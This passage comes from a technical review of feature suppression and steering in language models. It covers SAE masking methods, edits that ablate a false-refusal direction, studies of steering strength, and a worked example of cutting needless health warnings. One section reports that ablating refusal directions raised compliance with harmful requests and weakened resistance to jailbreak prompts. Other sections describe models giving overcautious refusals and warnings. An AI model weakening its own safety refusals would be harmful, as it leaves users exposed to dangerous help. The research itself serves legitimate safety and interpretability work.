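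The Gemma tests covered 25 combinations of task and representation, using the four SAEs and the model's own neurons as representations. APP raised perplexity least in all 25, while AURA had the best accuracy score most often, in 14. The 2025 preprint by Fereidouni and colleagues, which tested film-review sentiment instead of parts of speech and named entities, described APP as the strongest method for targeted removal. The published version describes it only as the least disruptive method and competitive with the others, which fits the results better.

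In DeepSeek, the ranking is less clear. On the SAE, AURA raised perplexity by 2.5 on parts of speech, while APP raised it by 7.1. Full masking had the best confidence score on emotions. Using the SAE improved most selectivity scores, but APP raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 on the SAE, compared with less than 0.3 on the model's own neurons.

### Weaker edits and more selective ones

In this experiment, "partial suppression" can mean reducing a feature without removing it, or removing it on some inputs but not others. Range masking does only the second. If a feature's activations on a category are roughly bell-shaped, as Fereidouni and colleagues found, about 99 percent of them lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. On the target category, range masking is therefore almost the same as zeroing, and it reduces accuracy by almost exactly the same amount.

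Full masking, range masking and adaptive dampening all edit the same features, so comparing them separates the effect of when the edit acts from the effect of how strong it is. Range masking edits the features only when their activations are typical, and adaptive dampening also weakens the edit. On news topics, perplexity rose by 4.76 with full masking, 0.54 with range masking and 0.36 with adaptive dampening. On the other four tasks in the table, too, most of the reduction came from leaving the features alone on atypical activations. Weakening the edit then reduced the remaining rise by 28 to 45 percent.

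That second step is probably the study's best evidence for reducing a feature instead of removing it. If adaptive dampening raises its factor linearly from 0 at the mean to 1 at the edge of the range, the features keep an average of about 32 percent of their activation on the target category. Yet with this SAE, the model's loss of accuracy on the target was within 1.2 points of its loss under zeroing on every task. On the other categories, the model kept more of its confidence than under range masking on all five tasks, and more of its accuracy on four.

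Adaptive dampening outperformed full masking in most comparisons. Across the four Gemma SAEs and five tasks, it had the better accuracy score in 16 of 20 cases, and the better confidence score and lower perplexity in all 20. In DeepSeek's SAE, it had the better accuracy score on four of the five tasks and the better confidence score on three. But adaptive dampening reduces activations by different fractions, removing one at the mean completely and barely reducing one at the edge, so these results don't establish that multiplying every activation by 0.3 would work equally well.

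AURA multiplies each feature by a constant factor, and it also did well. However, it edits every feature that detects the category, while full masking edits only the most active ones. We can't tell from these results how much of AURA's advantage comes from the milder factors and how much from the choice of features, and the same is true of APP. A fair test would compare zeroing AURA's features with scaling them by AURA's factors.

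Fereidouni and colleagues also examined why partial methods work better on some representations. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how much a feature's activations differ between categories, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). SAE features scored higher than the model's neurons. On news topics in Gemma, for example, the average was 0.71 for the 65,000-feature SAE and 0.37 for neurons. Selective edits depend on these differences between categories. APP was more precise on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, and AURA was more precise on them in all 40. Full masking was more precise on SAE features in only 19.

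Higher separation also correlated with better erasure, at 0.77 for the partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that full masking can't exploit well-separated features. That may be right, but each correlation probably rests on only about 35 data points, so the gap could easily be chance. The correlations also combine neurons with SAE features, which differ in more than their separation.

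### An edit with no later layers

All of these edits take place after the last layer, immediately before the model converts its activity into word scores. The argument about thresholds relied on later layers, where the toy feature at 3 could be strong enough for one computation but too weak for another. Here, apart from a rescaling of the whole vector, a feature's contribution to each word's score is proportional to its activation, so reducing the feature by 70 percent reduces its effect on the scores by about 70 percent.

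Partial suppression can still help in this position because the model's answer depends on which label scores highest, so a small reduction may be enough to move the target label out of first place. But this applies to choosing between labels, and doesn't show whether a computation in the middle of the network would still work with 30 percent of its input.

The researchers also edited only the token where the model gives its label. This isolates the effect on the decision, but the edit never acts on hundreds of successive words, and the model never continues from text it wrote under the edit. The loops and runaway answers that followed suppression in other experiments could not develop here, so a small rise in perplexity is weak evidence that a long answer would stay coherent.

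APP would be hard to use on free text. Its formula divides every activation among a fixed set of categories, which for news are world, sports, business and science. A word in a soup recipe belongs to none of them, but if it activates a feature within the typical range for sports, the formula will still assign it some probability of being sports and reduce the activation accordingly. The researchers estimated their densities from 16,000 to 120,000 labelled examples per dataset. Most concepts people want to suppress don't come with that many labelled examples, or with a complete list of alternatives.

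Finally, the published figures come from a single run of each experiment. The researchers repeated some experiments, including the one on news topics, and report identical outcomes. This suggests that the computation is reproducible, but it doesn't show how the results would vary with different examples.

### Removing part of a refusal direction

Research on needless refusals takes a different approach to partial removal and does test written answers. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) aimed to get chat models to answer harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill the lights in a room, without making them more willing to help with harmful ones. It used directions in the residual stream, without an SAE.

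The method averages the model's activations on three sets of 128 requests: harmful, harmless, and harmless but alarming. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a true-refusal direction $v$, and subtracting the harmless average from the alarming one gives a false-refusal direction $w$. The two directions overlap, so ablating $w$ by projection at every layer and token also removes much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In Llama 2 7B, this ablation raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3 to 46.1 percent.

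The remedy is to subtract some of the true-refusal direction from the false one before ablating it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\, v\,v^{\top}w.$$

Here $v$ has length one. With $\lambda = 1$, $w'$ has no overlap with $v$, and ablating $w'$ raised compliance with harmful requests only to 3.1 percent. Compliance with a difficult set of harmless requests still rose from 14.8 to 65.6 percent. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which Wang and colleagues call partial orthogonalization, some overlap remains, so ablation removes more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

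The coefficient is easy to misread. It doesn't set the fraction of a feature that survives, and the program always ablates $w'$ completely. A lower $\lambda$ also makes the edit stronger in practice, whereas a higher one protects the model's caution. But because $w'$ tilts towards the true-refusal direction as $\lambda$ falls, ablating it does suppress that direction partially. Suppose the original directions have a cosine of 0.8, and take some activity that points exactly along $v$. After the edit, its component along $v$ would be

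- 100 percent of its former size at $\lambda = 1$,
- 93 percent at $\lambda = 0.8$,
- 78 percent at $\lambda = 0.6$,
- 36 percent at $\lambda = 0$.

For example, at $\lambda = 1$, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. At 0.8 it agreed to help but warned that decapitation could harm the fish's health. At 0.6 it gave ordinary instructions. In three of the four models compared, values from 0.8 to 1 kept refusals of harmful requests relatively intact. In Llama 2 13B, these refusals stayed relatively intact at lower values too, apparently because its two directions overlapped less to begin with.

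Accuracy on MMLU barely changed at any value of $\lambda$. The researchers had made this likely by discarding candidate directions whose removal greatly changed the model's predictions for the first word of an answer. For each $\lambda$, they selected the most effective remaining candidate, which in Llama 3 8B could come from a different layer. Changing $\lambda$ can therefore change which direction the program ablates as well as how far it tilts, so a smooth change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that one signal is gradually weakening.

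Goyal and Daumé tested the method under harder conditions in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They put jailbreak prompts, texts designed to get around a model's safety training, in front of harmful requests. They then used a separate model to measure how often the answers were safe.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, before and after | With a jailbreak, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
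| Qwen 7B | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3B | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

The edit raised compliance with harmless requests in all four models, as intended, and MMLU and school-maths scores stayed within four points of their old values. It also appeared safe on plain harmful requests. It reduced safety only with jailbreaks, and the loss was largest in Llama 8B, which lost nearly half of its remaining safe answers.

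We would expect this result if the edit had used up a margin of safety, as in the toy case. Enough of the refusal signal would remain for the model to refuse a plain request, but a jailbreak would weaken the signal further and the model would comply. This explanation is a guess, since Goyal and Daumé measured answers and not the strength of the signal. They describe making the two directions fully perpendicular, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, the most cautious setting. If they did use that setting, even an edit built to preserve the true-refusal direction removed something the model needs to resist jailbreaks. The four other steering methods they tested also weakened the models' resistance, so the problem isn't specific to this one.

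### The comparison that is missing

We know of no study that both zeroes and scales the same SAE features while a model writes long free text, then scores that text for the target behaviour and for coherence. The closest experiments each lack an essential part of this design. Fereidouni and colleagues compare zeroing with weaker edits but study labels. Wang and colleagues study written answers but always ablate a whole direction. Lu and colleagues planned to compare several strengths but did not report which one produced their results.

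The small experiment on the deployment tag did vary the strength in generated stories, but halving the feature wasn't enough, which is evidence against partial suppression. Some evidence supports the other half of the argument, that damage grows faster than the size of the edit. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed Qwen's disclaimer feature by 500, about 90 percent of its answers to questions about its identity were intact, but at 1,000 only 29 percent were. However, both edits push the feature far below zero, and damage may not grow the same way between zero and the natural activation.

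A useful experiment would have to compare edits that reduce the unwanted behaviour equally, because a weaker edit is almost bound to do less harm. For instance, researchers could scale a set of features by 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and plot the coherence of the answers against the remaining rate of the unwanted behaviour. They could then zero only some of the features, enough to reduce the behaviour by the same amount, and see which answers read better. They could also repeat the edits on matched random features to measure how much of the damage any similar edit would cause.

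The choice of features matters because many have effects too small for such a test. Zeroing McKenzie and colleagues' 26 self-correction features lowered the share of answers with several attempts by only about two percentage points. If halving them had half that effect, the difference from the unedited model would be about one point. Even with thousands of answers per condition, as in that experiment, a one-point difference is less than two standard errors, so the researchers could not be confident that halving had any effect, let alone compare its side effects with those of zeroing.

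## Precision steering: choosing the strength, place and time of an edit

Precision steering means changing one behaviour by the intended amount without changing the rest of the model's output. It requires choosing which feature to edit and at which layer, how strongly to edit it, on which tokens, and when in an answer to start and stop. Most of what researchers know about these choices comes from turning features up, and some of it does not apply to suppressing them.

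### A narrow range of strengths

An edit's "sweet spot" is the range of strengths that changes the behaviour without spoiling the text. Anthropic looked for one in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a case study of social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found extreme values damaged coherence, off-target effects were hard to predict, and some features and tests responded much better than others.

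In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) measured such a range while trying to reproduce Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration in Llama 3.1 8B, using the Eiffel Tower instead. The chosen feature is in layer 15 of 32, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77. The basic edit added a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote repetitive nonsense at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11, so no single strength suited both prompts.

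Averages over 50 prompts showed the same pattern. At strengths below 5, the model behaved almost as if unedited. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but its fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, it wrote strings such as "E E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower. The best strength was 8.5. The typical length of the residual stream in this model is roughly equal to the layer number, so 8.5 is a little over half the length at layer 15. That proportion is a more useful starting point for another model than the raw number.

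This strength is also far below Anthropic's settings of five to ten times the feature's maximum activation, which would be about 24 to 48 here. Anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and Louapre could not explain why Claude stayed coherent under so much stronger steering.

Even the best strength worked poorly. On 400 other prompts, a judge model gave average scores of 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, each out of 2. The harmonic mean of each answer's three scores averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unedited model whose system prompt told it to mention the tower. The lowest possible harmonic mean above zero is 1, when all three scores are 1, so at least 56 percent of the edited model's answers must have scored zero on at least one of the three.

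Repetition accounted for much of the lost fluency. Less random sampling and a penalty on repeated tokens improved fluency without reducing mentions of the tower. But the penalty can hide loops that an edit would otherwise cause, so comparisons between edits should keep both settings fixed.

### Amplification and suppression

Suppressing the Eiffel Tower feature would be a much smaller intervention. Zeroing it would subtract at most about 4.77, and only on the 0.007 percent of tokens where it fires. Louapre added slightly less than 5 to every token with little effect on the model. If subtracting has equally little effect, zeroing this feature should not harm coherence. This reasoning does not extend to features that are strongly active all the time, like some of those in the reasoning model of Lu and colleagues.

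When several features represent the same concept, steering one well-chosen feature may be enough to add the concept but not to remove it, since the others would remain. Louapre found 19 Eiffel Tower features in seven layers and tuned the strengths of eight of them together. This was only marginally better than steering one feature, perhaps because the features carry the same information and one is enough to evoke the tower.

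In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama 3.2 1B for "helpful" features, which were more active on answers people had preferred, and "harmful" features, which were more active on answers people had rejected. They then added 10 to a feature's activation or subtracted 10 from it, and a judge model compared each edited answer with the original. Subtracting 10 makes an inactive feature strongly negative, so the subtraction is not partial suppression.

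They repeated the test with five SAEs, four of which had existing designs. The fifth, ScopeSAE, trains on a layer chosen separately for each token, based on how strongly that layer affects the next-token prediction. The last column gives the factor by which the edited model's relative perplexity grew when the strength rose from 10 to 20.

| SAE | Edited answer preferred, helpful feature suppressed | Edited answer preferred, harmful feature suppressed | Growth in relative perplexity |
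|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 35.0% | 62.9% | 1.60× |
| RouteSAE | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.98× |
| TopK | 34.0% | 40.0% | 4.34× |
| Gated | 38.0% | 40.0% | 1.67× |
| ReLU | 50.0% | 46.0% | 1.67× |

Suppressing a harmful feature should have improved the answers, but it did so only with ScopeSAE. With the TopK and Gated SAEs, the edited answers lost most comparisons whichever kind of feature was suppressed, which is consistent with the edit doing general damage. But each rate comes from about 50 comparisons, giving a margin of error of around 14 points, so many of these rates could be chance variation around 50 percent.

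Zeng and colleagues interpret the perplexity figures as a sign that side effects grow roughly in proportion to strength with ScopeSAE and faster than that with the others. The figures can't establish this. Let $R_{10}$ and $R_{20}$ be the perplexities at the two strengths, divided by the unedited model's. Because perplexity is exponential in the loss, an added loss exactly proportional to the strength would give

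$$R_{20} = R_{10}^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{R_{20}}{R_{10}} = R_{10}.$$

TopK's factor of 4.34 could therefore come from proportional growth, if its perplexity was already 4.34 times normal at strength 10. The published comparison gives only the growth factors, not the starting values needed to tell accelerating damage from damage that was already large.

### Clamping or adding

Louapre also tried clamping the Eiffel Tower feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5. The tower appeared more often, with no loss of fluency. AxBench, a steering test, had found the reverse in Gemma models.

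A clamp and an addition of the same size differ only where the feature is already active, which is mostly where the model is writing about the tower. If the natural activation there is 4, adding 8.5 raises it to 12.5, well into the range where the text became incoherent, while the clamp holds it at 8.5. Louapre suggests this explanation and a second one, that clamping overrides "suppressor" features that counteract the edit. The second seems less likely, because a clamp at layer 15 can't override anything that later layers do. Neither explanation has been tested, and the two studies used different models, concepts and SAEs, so the general question is open.

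For suppression, clamping to zero or scaling is safer than subtracting a fixed amount, because neither touches text on which the feature is silent.

### Editing some tokens and not others

An edit can be applied only when a condition is met. Conditional unlearning methods base this condition on the feature's own activation or the output of a separate classifier. The masking results of Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that such a condition can matter more than the strength of the edit.

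A condition has to be very selective to keep unwanted edits out of long answers. If it wrongly triggers on 1 percent of the tokens in unrelated text, and these errors are independent, the chance that a 500-token answer contains no edits is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent. If the rate is 0.007 percent, as for the Eiffel Tower feature, at most 3.5 percent of 500-token texts will contain an edited token. Real activations cluster by topic, so fewer texts would be affected in both cases, but each affected text would contain more edits.

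The size of the edit just above the threshold also matters. If a program clamps a feature to −20 whenever its activation exceeds 0.1, an activation of 0.09 is left unchanged, but one of 0.11 changes by 20.11. Scaling by 0.3 would reduce the second activation by only about 0.08. False alarms are usually weak activations, so scaling them does little harm, whereas a fixed clamp does its full harm even when the activation is weak.

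### Edits that fade

The strength can also change as the answer proceeds. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards working through maths problems step by step. Holding the added amount constant at 600 made the 2B model write "Since Since Since". A constant 200 kept some accuracy but was still not good. Xie therefore let the strength decay with each generated token $t$, counting from zero:

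$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}.$$

With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 4$, one of the best settings for the 9B model, the strength is 400 on the first token, 79 on the second, 25 on the third, 10 on the fourth and about 1 by the eighth. The method also typically rescales the edited stream to its original length, so a large edit changes the stream's direction without making it longer.

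| School maths problems (GSM8K), share correct | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Fading edit | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| No edit, one opening word supplied | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| No edit, eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

The scoring was generous, since it accepted a correct number anywhere in the answer. Supplying the opening word ("Since" for the smaller model, "to" for the larger one) worked about as well as the edit. The edit probably mainly selected the first word or two, after which the model continued from its own text. That would also explain why the edit could fade so quickly.

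A fading edit might work for suppressing refusals, which usually begin in the first few words. It would not work for a behaviour that can start anywhere, such as a stray French phrase in the fifth paragraph. An edit can also start late. Doan and colleagues, for example, ablated attention heads only once a loop had begun. Xie tested only amplification, so the effect of timing on coherence has yet to be measured for suppression.

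### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually choose the layer by rule of thumb. Louapre focused on the middle of the model because features there seem to represent abstract concepts, while Xie chose a layer about four fifths of the way through. Neither compared the same edit across all layers. Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores are concentrated in the last third of the model. This favours late layers for controlling which words the model produces, but not for changing the computation behind them.

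ScopeSAE chooses which layer to edit separately for each token. It estimates how much every candidate layer contributes to the next prediction and edits the one with the highest score. On ordinary text, its selections were spread across the middle half of the model. RouteSAE also lets the layer vary, but it learns to pick whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct, and 99.4 percent of its selections fell on a single layer. ScopeSAE needs an extra backward pass to calculate gradients, which adds to the computation required to generate text.

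### SAE steering against simple baselines

AxBench (2025), by Wu and colleagues, brought the choice of feature into dispute. According to Louapre's summary of the results, steering Gemma models with SAE features scored about 0.2 out of 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9. Wu and colleagues concluded that steering a model's internal activity was still much less effective than prompting or fine-tuning.

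Jørgensen and Hansen object that AxBench did not give SAEs a fair chance. AxBench took its features from SAEs with published labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to concepts using texts with topic labels. They counted a feature as predicting the topic if it fired on more than a threshold share of a text's tokens. They rated these predictions by a version of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts the feature picks out that are about the topic) and recall (the share of texts about the topic that the feature picks out). For example, a baseball feature has poor precision if it also fires on every other sport, and poor recall if it fires only on pitchers.

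With features chosen this way, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional weights, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting a somewhat unfair competitor because developers train these models to follow instructions, but they accept that the comparison matters for most applications.

Their objection seems right. Arad and colleagues also raised AxBench scores considerably just by discarding features with low output scores, so the original result partly reflected poor feature selection. However, better selection in this case required a collection of labelled texts for each concept, and prompting still outperforms SAE steering in AxBench, the rebuttal and the Eiffel Tower experiment. All of these comparisons concern adding a concept, so they don't show whether prompting is as hard to beat when the aim is to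 remove a behaviour.

### What Auto Steer costs

Sprejer and colleagues measured how steering affects a model's other abilities. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of feature edits. The tool generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish the two, and searches for suitable activation values for those features.

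The researchers combined 14 requested behaviours with 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. A judge model rated behaviour and coherence on scales of up to 5.

| | Neither | Instruction in the prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
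| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the instruction did, but it lowered accuracy by an average of about 20 points in the small model and about 13 in the large one. The loss varied widely between behaviours. The small model's accuracy was 60.8 percent when it was steered to be concise, but 24.7 percent, about what guessing would give, when it was steered to be "educational and accessible". Some of these losses came from missing formatting, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag.

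Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. But the instruction barely changed behaviour, by 0.20 points in the small model and 0.02 in the large one, which may be partly why it preserved accuracy. They also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and acknowledge that a lower one might preserve more accuracy. The default could easily have been too strong, given how narrow the usable range was for the Eiffel Tower feature. The results are a reason for caution when using the tool at its default setting, but they don't establish the "fundamental" trade-off the researchers describe.

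### Forecasting side effects

A full sweep for every candidate feature takes a lot of computation, so it would help to predict which features are likely to cause side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to do this for 300 features in each of four models. The edit added a feature's direction once, at the last token of a 48-token text. Duan avoided clamping because the same clamp can raise a feature's activation on one text and lower it on another.

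Duan measured two kinds of side effect. Stability is how consistently the edit changes the output from text to text. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the scores of all vocabulary items on text $i$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $n$ texts, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|.$$

A value of 1 means every text's scores move along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output scores.

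Duan forecast features' side effects from statistics that can be computed without steering, including how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it fires alongside them, and how strongly it promotes or demotes output words. Duan fitted a regression to the measured side effects of some features and used it to rank others, then tested the 25 to 32 features with the best forecasts and the same number with the worst on new texts.

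| Model | Stability, best and worst forecasts | Collateral spread, best and worst forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The forecasts are informative, especially about collateral spread in Llama, where the features with the best forecasts disturbed about a quarter fewer other features for the same effect. But in the two larger models, stability was only about 0.2 even for the best candidates, so the effect on one text was a poor guide to the effect on another. A good forecast identifies the better features in an SAE, but even those may be unreliable.

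The most informative statistic also differed between models. In GPT-2 small, it was crowding, meaning how close a feature's direction lies to its nearest neighbours. In Llama, the most informative statistic for collateral spread was the feature's direct effect on output words, and for stability it was the length of the feature's decoder direction. A developer would therefore have to steer and measure a sample of features in each new SAE before forecasting the rest. Duan's main experiments used only a strength of 1, and doubling it in GPT-2 small weakened the advantage in collateral spread. The forecasts may not apply to ablation, because Duan's edit also changed texts on which the feature was inactive.

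### A worked protocol for one unwanted behaviour

Suppose a cooking assistant adds needless health warnings to its recipes, such as a caution about the acidity of tomatoes. Its developer wants fewer of these warnings, but the assistant must still warn people about undercooked chicken. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Set the targets before running anything. Here, needless warnings may appear in at most 15 percent of ordinary recipes, and necessary warnings must appear in at least 90 percent of the answers that need them. At least 97 percent of answers must be well formed, and accuracy on unrelated questions may fall by no more than 2 points.
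2. Collect 400 prompts for ordinary recipes, 400 for risky foods and 400 unrelated questions. Set aside 800 more of each for a final test.
3. Find a group of features that are active on warnings and have high output scores. Zero the group. If the warnings continue, look for backup features before trying any weaker edit.
4. Multiply the group's natural activations by $\alpha$, going from 1 to 0 and then below zero. Keep the error term and the sampling settings the same throughout. Use the editing software at $\alpha = 1$ too, so that the baseline includes any faults in the software.
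5. Repeat the sweep with several groups of random features that match the originals in frequency and strength.
6. Apply the coherence gate to each setting as a whole, with a loop detector, a diversity measure and a judge that checks whether the answer is on task.

The sweep might give these results:

| Setting | Needless warnings | Needless warnings, random features | Necessary warnings | Well-formed answers | Unrelated accuracy |
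|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 40% | 40% | 95% | 99% | 70% |
| $\alpha = 0.7$ | 33% | 40% | 95% | 99% | 70% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 24% | 39% | 94% | 99% | 70% |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 12% | 39% | 92% | 98% | 69% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 8% | 38% | 74% | 97% | 68% |
| $\alpha = -0.5$ | 6% | 37% | 55% | 91% | 64% |
| $\alpha = -1$ | 5% | 33% | 40% | 72% | 55% |
| Instruction only | 18% | – | 93% | 99% | 70% |

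Only $\alpha = 0.3$ meets every target. At 0.5, the assistant gives too many needless warnings. Zeroing the features removes a few more of these, but the assistant then fails to warn about risky food in a quarter of the cases where it should. A developer who measured only needless warnings and coherence would have chosen zero, since the answers are still well formed.

General damage does not explain the drop in needless warnings at 0.3, because editing random features lowers them by only one point, while editing the chosen features lowers them by 28. At −1 the random features lower warnings by seven points, and more than a quarter of the edited answers are malformed, so the low warning rate there is partly due to general damage. The negative settings are still worth running, because if warnings had stayed at 40 percent until the setting fell below zero, the developer would know that the edit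 worked by reversing the features rather than removing them.

The instruction misses the target by three points. If it had reached 12 percent, there would have been little reason to edit the model. The developer should also try combining a clearer instruction with a milder edit, since the Auto Steer results show that the two together can have a different effect from either alone.

The chosen setting passes narrowly. Its rate of 92 percent for necessary warnings, measured on 400 prompts, has a 95 percent interval of about 89 to 95, which includes values below the target. Picking the best of several settings on the same prompts also favours settings that scored well by luck. The developer therefore tests $\alpha = 0.3$ once on the 800 prompts set aside. If the rate is again 92 percent, the interval narrows to 90.1 to 93.9 and the setting passes. If the rate is 88 percent, the developer should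 reconsider which features to edit, or edit them only when the prompt contains no risky food, and test the new edit on prompts not used to choose it.
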